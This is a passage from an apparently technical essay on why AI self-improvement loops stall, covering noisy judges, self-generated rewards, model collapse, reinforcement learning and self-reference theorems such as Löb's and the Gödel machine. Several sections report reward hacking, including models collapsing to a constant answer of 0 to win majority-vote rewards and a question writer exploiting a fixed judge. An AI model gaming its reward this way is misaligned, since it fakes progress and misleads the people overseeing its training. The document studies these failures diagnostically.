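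When they repeated the loop, the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds. In the example above, a judge that kept accepting 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would take the model from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84%. So if the gap closes well before accuracy reaches 100%, the judge can no longer tell right from wrong among the answers the model now gives. *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) bases a model of training on the same idea.

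A researcher can detect this fault by labeling a small random sample of answers in each round and logging the judge's acceptance rate separately for right and wrong ones. If the two rates converge, the judge is no longer distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate can't reveal this, because it may rise when the model improves or when the judge gets worse.

### Saturation with an exact verifier

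A loop can also level off when the evaluator makes no mistakes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop that asks n questions per round, keeps the correct answers and trains on them. If x is the model's present accuracy, the loop keeps about nx answers, so a better model gets more training data. Leaving out a small correction, the theory guarantees that accuracy after the next round will, with high probability, be at least

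F(x) = 1 − h − K/√(nx)

Here h is the small share of questions on which the model does unusually badly, and K depends mainly on the number of possible models that training selects from.

With h = 0.05, K = 10 and n = 2,500 questions per round, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 30% to 58%, then 69%, then 71%, where it stops. More accepted data improves the next model, but the benefit shrinks with the square root of the amount, and the amount can't exceed n however accurate the model is. With 10,000 questions per round, the guarantee levels off at 84%. If the model starts below about 5%, the 2,500-question loop accepts so little data that the guarantee falls.

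F is only a lower bound, so its plateau does not prove that the model must stop there. The experiments give more direct evidence because they measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on easy problems from the DeepMind Mathematics collection.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
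| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 600 questions per round | 27.5% | 21.6% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, 2,400 questions | 27.5% | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| Same, with up to 16 attempts per question | 27.5% | 30.4% | 31.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepMind Mathematics | 85.1% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The loops worked best on tasks of moderate difficulty. With 600 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model ended four points below where it started, although its evaluator was exact. Adding more questions fixed this, which a better evaluator could not have done. Three rounds are too few to show where most of these runs would level off.

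### Rewards that a model generates for itself

Majority voting provides a reward when the correct answers are not available. The model attempts each problem several times, and the loop rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with one based on correct answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting, and ran a control that rewarded correct answers on the same problems.

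At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the control on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its own reward kept rising. He et al. tried other settings and four other self-generated rewards, and nearly all of the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The control used the same starting model and problems, so the collapse suggests a fault in the reward rather than too little training or a lack of capacity in the model.

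Majority voting makes the model's most common answer more likely, which explains both the early gains and the later collapse. Let p be the probability of that answer on one problem, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If each update ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but less far. Voting therefore helps on problems where the most common answer is right and entrenches the error on the rest. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

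This account does not explain the whole collapse, since a model that settled on its initial majority answers would stop changing. A model can also learn to make its attempts agree without solving the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained with majority votes on science questions worked out 68.4 grams as the answer to a chemistry problem, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a wheel. Every attempt agreed, so each one earned the full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the self-assigned reward jumping at about the time that test accuracy collapsed.

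He et al. also found that runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on the smaller sets changed the model's overall behaviour less. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on other tests. Self-generated rewards therefore don't always lead to collapse, though a few dozen problems offer little room for sustained improvement.

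The collapse can be used to test a starting model. Across seven models, those that survived majority-vote training for longer also gained more from training with the true reward. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that training with the true reward did, and it needed no known correct answers. The fine-tuned models lasted longer than their base versions despite starting with lower entropy, which is further evidence against entropy as the cause of a stall.

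### Ranking evaluators by strength

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, as the strongest evaluators and a model's unaided assessment of itself as the weakest, with test suites and learned judges in between. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the evaluator is stronger. But strong evaluators are mostly available in mathematics and programming, which may suit self-improvement for other reasons too. Changing the evaluator on a single task, as the control run with true rewards did, gives better evidence of the evaluator's effect.

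An evaluator's strength also depends on the task. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, which on this task requires only arithmetic. The same model would make a poor judge of trivia. Around step 200, the model began to exploit the judge and its verdicts became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Even on Countdown, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two verification prompts tried, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

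### Replacing the evaluator at the stall

The direct test for a faulty reward is to resume training from the stalled checkpoint with a stronger evaluator and the same compute. The experimenter makes several copies of the checkpoint and continues half with the old evaluator and half with the new one. All the copies should get the same tasks, rollouts and training steps. They should be judged on a held-out test that neither evaluator scores, because the new evaluator might give higher marks for the same work. If only the copies with the stronger evaluator improve, the old reward was limiting the loop.

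The evaluator's compute counts as well. A judge that writes a long analysis of every answer may use more compute than the rollout it judges, so the copies with the old evaluator should get extra rollouts that use the same total compute.

Published experiments come close to this test but don't quite perform it. Song and colleagues varied which model checked the answers, and He's control used true rewards, but neither study replaced the evaluator of a loop that had already stalled. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) changed the judge while the loop was running. Its system uses one model to write questions, a second to answer them and a third to judge the answers. When the judge stayed fixed, the question writer learned to earn a high reward by exploiting the judge's uncertainty. Retraining the judge on the loop's own data substantially reduced the problem, and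 adding some real data to the judge's training raised test accuracy further.

A stalled checkpoint can be too damaged for a better evaluator to help. Suppose a model has learned to answer 0 to every question. An exact verifier marks 16 of 16 rollouts wrong, every advantage is zero, and training with GRPO can't restart. Someone who ran only this test would wrongly clear the old reward, which had caused the damage. The experiment therefore needs a second set of copies from a checkpoint saved well before the plateau, again with both evaluators. If the old evaluator produces no gain from the stalled checkpoint and leads the earlier one back to the same plateau, the results with the stronger evaluator suggest the following:

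| From the stalled checkpoint | From the earlier checkpoint | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Passes the old plateau | The old reward was at fault, and the model can still recover |
| Stays flat | Passes the old plateau | The old reward was at fault and damaged the model |
| Stays flat | Stops at the old plateau | Something else limits the loop, or the new evaluator shares the fault |

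### Separating a better reward from added information

A stronger evaluator usually brings information as well as a better direction. When half the answers are right, an exact verdict carries one bit of information. A judge that is wrong at random 20% of the time provides only

1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

With the same compute, 10,000 rollouts can therefore provide up to 10,000 bits from the exact evaluator and up to 2,800 from the judge. If the loop restarts, a lack of outside information could still explain the stall.

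Replacing the evaluator works best as a test of the reward when the new evaluator adds no facts about the world. In Countdown, the question already gives the rules and the target, so an exact checker only does arithmetic that the model could have done. In trivia, any evaluator that recognises the right date must already contain that date, so if the model improves after the replacement, the cause could be either a better reward or new information.

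For tasks between these extremes, we can test whether the stronger evaluator's information helps as much when the loop gets it as training examples. Suppose the evaluator is an answer key for 1,000 problems. One set of copies uses the key to score rollouts, while another keeps the old evaluator and trains on the 1,000 answers as ordinary examples. If only the first set improves, the reward was probably at fault. If both sets improve by a similar amount, the loop probably lacked the information in the key. The comparison is imperfect because scoring also gives the model information about which of its own attempts were wrong.

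A further control keeps the amount of information roughly the same and changes only the kind of error. It flips the exact evaluator's verdicts at random until they are wrong as often as the old evaluator's were at the start of the loop. The model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. If the loop improves with the randomly flipped verdicts and stalls with the old evaluator, the pattern of the old evaluator's errors caused the stall.

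## Testing whether the loop lacks outside information

Even an accurate evaluator can only choose among the candidates a loop produces. If every candidate lacks the same fact about the world, better scoring will not supply it, and the loop needs outside information.

A loop that lacks outside information is missing knowledge of the world, whereas a limit on self-description is a gap in a system's knowledge of its own parts. People often mistake the first for the second because both arguments begin with a closed system that cannot get beyond itself. A model with a perfect description of its own weights still wouldn't know the melting point of an alloy that nobody has measured. Access to every laboratory in the world could give a model that melting point, but it could still have no idea which of its weights to change to become a better chemist.

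### What happens without a filter

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Its developers sample 20 answers, keep them all, and train a successor to give each answer as often as it appears in the sample. On average, A makes up 10% of the sample, so the successor's expected accuracy is still 10%. But the sample has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no A. In that case the successor never answers A, and neither does any model trained on its output.

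Eventually, each line of models ends up giving only one answer. Across many repetitions, that answer is A one time in ten and B nine times in ten, so average accuracy stays at 10%. Larger samples slow this down, but very rare answers can still disappear. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Researchers call this kind of degradation over generations of models that learn from their predecessors' output model collapse.

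If a checker filtered every B out of the 20 samples, the successor would always answer A, unless the samples contained no A, which happens 12% of the time.

### The argument from closed loops

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, develop this into a general argument that a model can't improve indefinitely by training on data it generates. Much of the paper concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs, but the argument about self-training doesn't depend on it. That argument has four premises.

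1. Imitation has no direction. If a successor R trains on samples from a model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R). H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which the successor cannot change. KL(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

2. Finite samples lose variety. Let V be the chance that two random answers from a model differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples, the expected value of V shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. With 20 samples, more than half the variety has gone after 14 rounds.

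3. Outside data can correct the drift, even in shrinking doses. Suppose that in each round a share α of the next model's distribution comes from a fixed outside source, and the rest from the current model. The initial error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, half the error remains for ever.

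4. Processing adds no information about the world. Let M be an unknown fact, D the loop's observations, B its background knowledge and Y its output. The data-processing inequality states that I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B), where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that a loop needs some criterion of improvement other than agreement with its own output. They limit their mathematics to the loops they specify, since real training also involves things like retrieval and selective data curation. The analysis also changes if a loop includes any verifier, tool or experiment, because these can supply outside information. A system could run without people and still receive such information if it read instruments or submitted its proofs to a checker.

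These limits don't apply to most working self-improvement loops. Strozzi's model and *Self-Harness* both had tests that the model did not write. Even the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues improved for a while. The data-processing inequality allows this because the right answers were already among the model's rollouts.

Zenil and colleagues also ran three small loops on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits. Every loop started with the same eight bits and ran for 14 rounds. The closed loop added its own prediction to its evidence in each round and ended with 53.8% accuracy on a 64-bit continuation, barely better than guessing. A loop that received one true bit per round, at a random position, reached 99.0%, and one that selected which bit to receive reached 100%. This difference is unsurprising, because only the second and third loops received new true bits. The more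 useful finding is that all three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so such agreement can't show whether a loop is improving.

### Retraining OLMo-2 on its own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tried pure imitation on full-sized language models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real passage. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

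| Real text at the start | 7B model, from the start to round 3 | 13B model, from the start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9, 59.5, 58.9, 58.6 | 65.3, 64.5, 64.2, 63.6 |
| 3 tokens | 59.9, 59.2, 58.7, 58.4 | 65.3, 64.6, 64.0, 63.1 |
| 64 tokens | 59.9, 59.8, 59.5, 59.0 | 65.3, 64.0, 63.9, 63.6 |

The average fell in every round in all six settings. Each drop was small, and there were no repeated runs, but noise is unlikely to produce 18 falls out of 18. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model itself did not help either. After one round, the smaller model scored between 59.5 and 59.9.

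Lower text quality seems more likely to be the main cause than loss of variety. GPT-4o chose texts from the original corpus over generated texts in 77% to 98% of comparisons, whereas the diversity of the generated text had no consistent relationship with the scores.

As a control, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings. After training on a mixture that OLMo-2's developers use for a later stage of training, the smaller model's score rose to 60.6 and the larger model's stayed at 65.3, so real text improved one model and only prevented a decline in the other. After training on more of the original corpus, the smaller model's score rose to 66.3 and the larger model's fell slightly to 65.1. The smaller model's gain is hard to believe because it includes a 19-point rise on one reading test after more training on familiar material.

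Nakamura and colleagues infer that successful self-improvement in other studies probably came from human-designed pipelines that brought in outside intelligence. That is plausible, but they did not test such a pipeline.

### Why self-play works without human data

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most famous apparent counterexample, the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and beat human experts. Theorem-proving systems can also generate their own conjectures and proofs, and learn from the proofs that a checker accepts.

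In both cases, fixed rules replace human data. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps, however confident the model is. These verdicts count as outside information because the model doesn't generate them, but a short program can produce as many as the loop needs.

In Claude Shannon's sense of information, the verdicts add nothing to the rules, because his measure doesn't account for computation. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, just as the number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, but someone still has to work them out. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in which one entry is marked. Suppose the list has 1,024 entries and a reader has time to check 512. Half the time, the reader finds the mark and gains 10 bits. Otherwise the reader rules out half the entries and gains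 1 bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits. With more time, the reader could get all 10 bits from the same list.

They also measured this effect with their hidden rules. They gave a search 16 bits of evidence and let it test longer and longer rules. Its accuracy on the next 64 bits rose to 75% without any new observations, while a small Transformer trained on the same 16 bits reached 54%. The comparison with the Transformer is unfair, because the search also had the information in its starting list of 11,250 candidate rules, which included the right one.

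A stalled loop lacks outside information if even unlimited computing time wouldn't be enough to derive the missing answers from what the loop already has. In Go, formal mathematics and Countdown puzzles, the answers can be derived this way, so extra data can only save computation. No amount of self-play would reveal the side effects of a new drug, because they can't be derived from what the loop has. Zenil and colleagues point out that open-ended science is harder than a game because the system must also decide what to measure.

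### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had shown it, but it is less clear that language models do so when they train against a verifier. Reinforcement learning may only make solutions the model can already produce more likely, as in Strozzi's experiment. Researchers usually call this sharpening. A loop that only sharpens will stall even with a perfect verifier, and will then need solutions from outside.

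Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Most of the rare correct answers they inspected had valid reasoning behind them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether better exploration, or tasks with many steps of interaction, would change the result.

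Later work found that many of these crossings are statistically weak. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, and no crossing survived a correction for multiple comparisons. The token limits also distort the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their starting model, at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

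The real losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems. For example, a starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Training helped with hard problems on average but left the model repeating the same wrong answer on a few. Similarly, *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the starting model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.

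*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) looked for new abilities in 20 released models. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem was beyond the starting model, and of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, just 3.5% held up after further sampling or reading. These models had learned from long worked solutions before reinforcement learning, which may have left less for it to add.

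There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. They report that the model learned combinations it had never seen and that the skill carried over to longer chains. Training it to predict the same data did not have this effect. They argue that the sharpening result holds only on tasks where the starting model already does well. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the model could solve 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to rule out sharpening.

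*Select and Improve* (2026) found, against Yuan's result, that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to combine skills but could not create it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two. Qu gave small models two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. The test problems chain two to four operations. The results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, show how much depends on the earlier training:

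| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F and 100 chains | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F and 300 chains | 0.3%, 17.2% | 3.3%, 37.6% |
| F and G | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F, G and 100 chains | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| F, G and 300 chains | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |

Although the model knew both operations, reinforcement learning worked only once the model occasionally solved a whole chain. It then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. Another model, Gemma-3-1B, improved without seeing any chains, probably because it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

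The experiments are small and artificial, but they fit the wider evidence that sharpening is common when the starting model is already competent, and that new abilities appear when it is weak but occasionally succeeds.

### Adding information at equal compute

To test whether the loop lacks outside information, we can copy the stalled checkpoint as in the evaluator test, but change only the information and keep the evaluator and total compute the same. Some copies continue with the old material. The others get either the same number of tokens of new data or access to an environment that returns facts the loop does not have, such as a database or a laboratory instrument. The final test must not overlap with the new data, because otherwise a model could improve by memorising answers. If only the copies with new information improve, the loop probably lacked it.

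The control that Nakamura and colleagues ran comes close to this design, since only the text differed. The self-trained models did worse even though they used extra compute to write their text. However, those models were declining rather than stalled.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared more data with more compute. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and measured how much reinforcement learning then improved its mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased that gain substantially, but making the model four times as large did not. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model used more than three times as much compute as the one with extra data. However, the larger model started from a higher score, and the comparison covers only the gain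 from reinforcement learning, not the final score.

A loop may restart clearly on outside data even if it lacked no facts. Qu's model had learned both F and G, so it had what it needed to work out any chain, yet it stayed at zero until it was given 100 examples. The examples may only have spared it a long search. To check this, the experimenter can sample the stalled model very heavily, collect the solutions that the verifier accepts, and train a third group of copies on as many of them as there were outside examples. If the model's own solutions restart the loop just as well, the loop lacked compute, since more search would have been enough. If only the outside solutions work, a lack of information is more likely.

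A loop that stays stalled after receiving outside information may still lack information, so the experimenter should try several amounts before ruling out a shortage. When Qu's models had not learned G separately, 100 chains made no difference but 300 did. The form of the information may matter too, because a loop can receive the information it lacks and still fail to learn from it. Shan Yang gave an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, in five different ways, but could not show that any of them beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

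## What the theorems on self-reference allow and forbid

A loop with enough compute, an accurate evaluator and all the facts it needs could still stall if it can't describe itself well enough to find the next change. People who favour this explanation often cite theorems about self-reference, some of which seem to rule out self-improvement altogether. The same mathematics also shows that some surprising things are possible. For example, a system can contain a complete description of itself, which the simplest version of their argument denies.

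### Programs that contain their own description

A program can't contain a plain copy of its whole text, because the copy would be as long as the program and leave no room for anything else. It can, however, rebuild its text from a shorter piece. This two-line Python program prints exactly its own code:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine. The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, so the template is both the pattern for the output and the text inserted into it.

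A program can do more with its rebuilt text than print it. If we change the second line to `print(len(s % s))` and change the template to match, the program prints 50, its own length in characters.

Kleene proved in 1938 that this works for every computation. Write φₑ(x) for the result of running program e on input x. For any computable task g that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program e with

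φₑ(x) = g(e, x)

A programmer can therefore include "get my own code" as a step in any program. Kleene's second recursion theorem is usually stated slightly differently. If f is a procedure that turns any program text into another and always finishes, then some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from it.

The proof uses the same construction as a quine. Let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text and then runs the resulting program. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) from u, and set e = d(v). Running e first runs v on v's own text, which produces f(d(v)) = f(e), and then runs f(e). So e and f(e) always give the same result. To get the first form of the theorem, let f(y) be the text of a program that computes g(y, x) from x.

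Von Neumann had used a description in the same two ways in the late 1940s, when he designed a machine that builds copies of itself. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he wanted to explain why machines usually make things simpler than themselves while living things evolve into more complex ones. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of parts. A constructor, A, builds whatever a tape describes. A copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller, C, directs both. The machine's own tape describes A, B and C. The controller has B copy the tape, has A build a new machine from the description, and attaches one copy of the tape to the new machine. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because B copies it.

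If the tape describes an extra part, D, every descendant has that part too. A random change to D's section of the tape passes to all later generations and may be useful, while a change to the sections for A, B or C can leave the offspring sterile. Such a machine can therefore have descendants more complex than itself.

Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum number of parts "below which complication is degenerative", meaning that machines build others simpler than themselves. Above it, machines can build others at least as complex as themselves. He gave no figure for this threshold and no precise definition of complication, which he described as "the potentiality to do things". The threshold also depends on what the machine has to build, since researchers later made much simpler self-reproducing patterns by giving up the ability to construct arbitrary machines.

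A program can therefore contain a full description of its own code. Software rarely needs to, since an agent whose harness is stored in files can read them. It is harder to determine what a system can work out from its own description.

### Predicting a result without running the program

An improver would save a lot of compute if it could tell what a new version of itself would do without running it. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that no general method can do this. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) states his result for programs that answer yes or no within a time limit T. A method can predict every such answer, but it must take longer than T for some programs.

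Suppose a predictor could always find the answer well before the limit. We could then write a program that gets its own text, runs the predictor on it and gives the opposite answer. This program finishes within the limit and makes the prediction wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

The result applies only to methods that work on every program, and many particular programs have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer almost at once. Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a program with n^2.0001 steps available can simulate any program that takes n² steps. An outside computer only slightly faster than the system could therefore predict it, even without a shortcut.

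A system can't simulate its whole run within that same run if simulating a step takes more computation than executing it. If simulating each step takes ten real steps, then during a million-step run the system can simulate at most the first 100,000 steps of that run. But it can run a complete copy of itself on a smaller task, or start the copy as a separate program and wait for it to finish.

For a self-improvement loop, the result means that the evaluator may have to run a candidate to find out how well it works. If each test run takes an hour, improvement is slow, but more compute reduces the problem.

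### Deciding whether a change is an improvement

Running a candidate on a few tasks doesn't show how it will behave on the others, and no evaluator can always determine this from the code. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Behaviour here means the results a program gives for each input.

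Suppose the property is a score of at least 90% on some test with no time limit, and G is a program that achieves it. For any other program p, we can write a program that runs p, ignores the result and then does whatever G does. This combined program scores as well as G if p finishes, and scores zero if p never finishes, because it never gets to answer. An evaluator that could always determine which score the combined program would get could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

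Rice's theorem applies to any program that judges software, whether or not it is judging itself, and to people who follow a fixed procedure for reviewing code. It rules out a procedure that correctly classifies every possible program by its behaviour, but a self-improvement loop only has to recognise some improvements and can reject anything it can't judge. Compilers, for example, speed up software using rewrites that engineers know to be safe. A time limit on the test also removes the obstacle, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* showed for bounded scores, although the test then gives no information about what a candidate would do after the limit.

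### Trusting a successor

A cautious system might accept a new version of itself only if it could prove that version safe, but this rule leads to a problem that does depend on self-reference. Let S be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that can prove basic facts about arithmetic and about its own proofs, and write □P for "S proves P". Löb's theorem states that if S proves □P → P, then S also proves P. So S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself.

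1. Self-reference, of the kind that makes quines possible, supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P.
2. If S proves L, it can also prove □L, by checking its own proof, and can then derive P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Combined with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So S proves L.
4. S can therefore prove □L, and from □L and L it derives P.

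If P is the statement 0 = 1, a consistent S can't prove P and so can't prove □P → P either. S therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, examined what this means for an agent that acts only when S proves the action safe. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If the successor is more capable, the agent can't list in advance everything it will do. It needs a general guarantee that, for every action b,

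□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if a formal system S proves Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the agent needs S to prove, for every action b, that if S proves Safe(b), then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove Safe(b) for every action, including the dangerous ones. So the agent can't approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

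The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₁ be S₀ with added axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, and build S₂ from S₁ and S₃ from S₂ in the same way. An agent that uses S₃ can approve one that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀, where the sequence ends. Building more systems this way allows more generations, but each generation can still prove less than the one before it.

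Researchers have looked for better ways around the obstacle. One early proposal, Marcello's Waterfall, runs into what *Vingean Reflection* calls the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self to reach a goal has no reason to reach it now, and since this is true at every later moment too, it can put the goal off for ever. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid Löb's obstacle.

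Probabilities offer another way around the problem, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to study agents that maximise expected utility. Its first result covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, a rule assigning an action to every possible observation, before it observes anything. The paper assumes that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, so any policy that involves self-modification has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore has no reason to alter its own later decisions.

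The result shows that an agent can trust its future self, but not that the agent can improve. An agent that has already found the best possible policy has nothing to gain from a better way of thinking. Demski and colleagues find it unrealistic for an agent to choose everything in one enormous computation, so they also study an agent that chooses one action at a time. Their first proof for that agent has to assume that it never gets stuck in a policy worse than another it could adopt. They say this assumption leaves too little for the agent's own reasoning to explain. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

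The simplest remedy is to prevent the machine from rewriting its own checker. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working system of this type. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it. Her example is a programming language in which programs can modify the interpreter while it runs. Each change needs a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that it extends the language without altering what already worked.

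In the original language, `(2 3 4)` has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. The checker accepts a change that makes a number in the function position multiply what follows, so the expression now gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves. A system can use a sound checker without proving that the checker is sound. The proofs show only that a change preserves old behaviour, so a loop would still have to test whether the new behaviour is an improvement.

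### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-improver that relies on proof also asks it to prove the improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. Its initial software includes axioms that describe its hardware, that same software, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to everything it might achieve. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's past and future, he notes that the self-description involves no circularity. The software also includes a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs and looks for one of the form

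utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing the search

Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. For example, a machine might earn 1 unit an hour and have 100 hours left. It could switch now to a version that earns 2 an hour, and ten more hours of searching would produce one that earns 3. If the first switch deletes the proof searcher, switching yields 200 units and waiting yields 10 + 90 × 3 = 280, so the machine doesn't switch. If the new version keeps the searcher and finds the second rewrite just as quickly, switching now yields 20 + 270 = 290, so the machine switches.

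In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal, meaning that making the change is better than waiting, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine may still never find the best possible program, or any improvement at all. Many useful changes have no proof that the searcher could find, especially when their value depends on a complicated world that the axioms would have to describe.

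Löb's theorem can also be an obstacle. In the example, the machine must show that switching is worth 290 units before it has found the second rewrite. Unless it can derive the later gain another way, it has to assume that whatever its successor later proves in the same formal system is true.

### Bounds on complexity

The theorems of Chaitin and Legg come closest to supporting the idea that a system can't build anything more complex than itself. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

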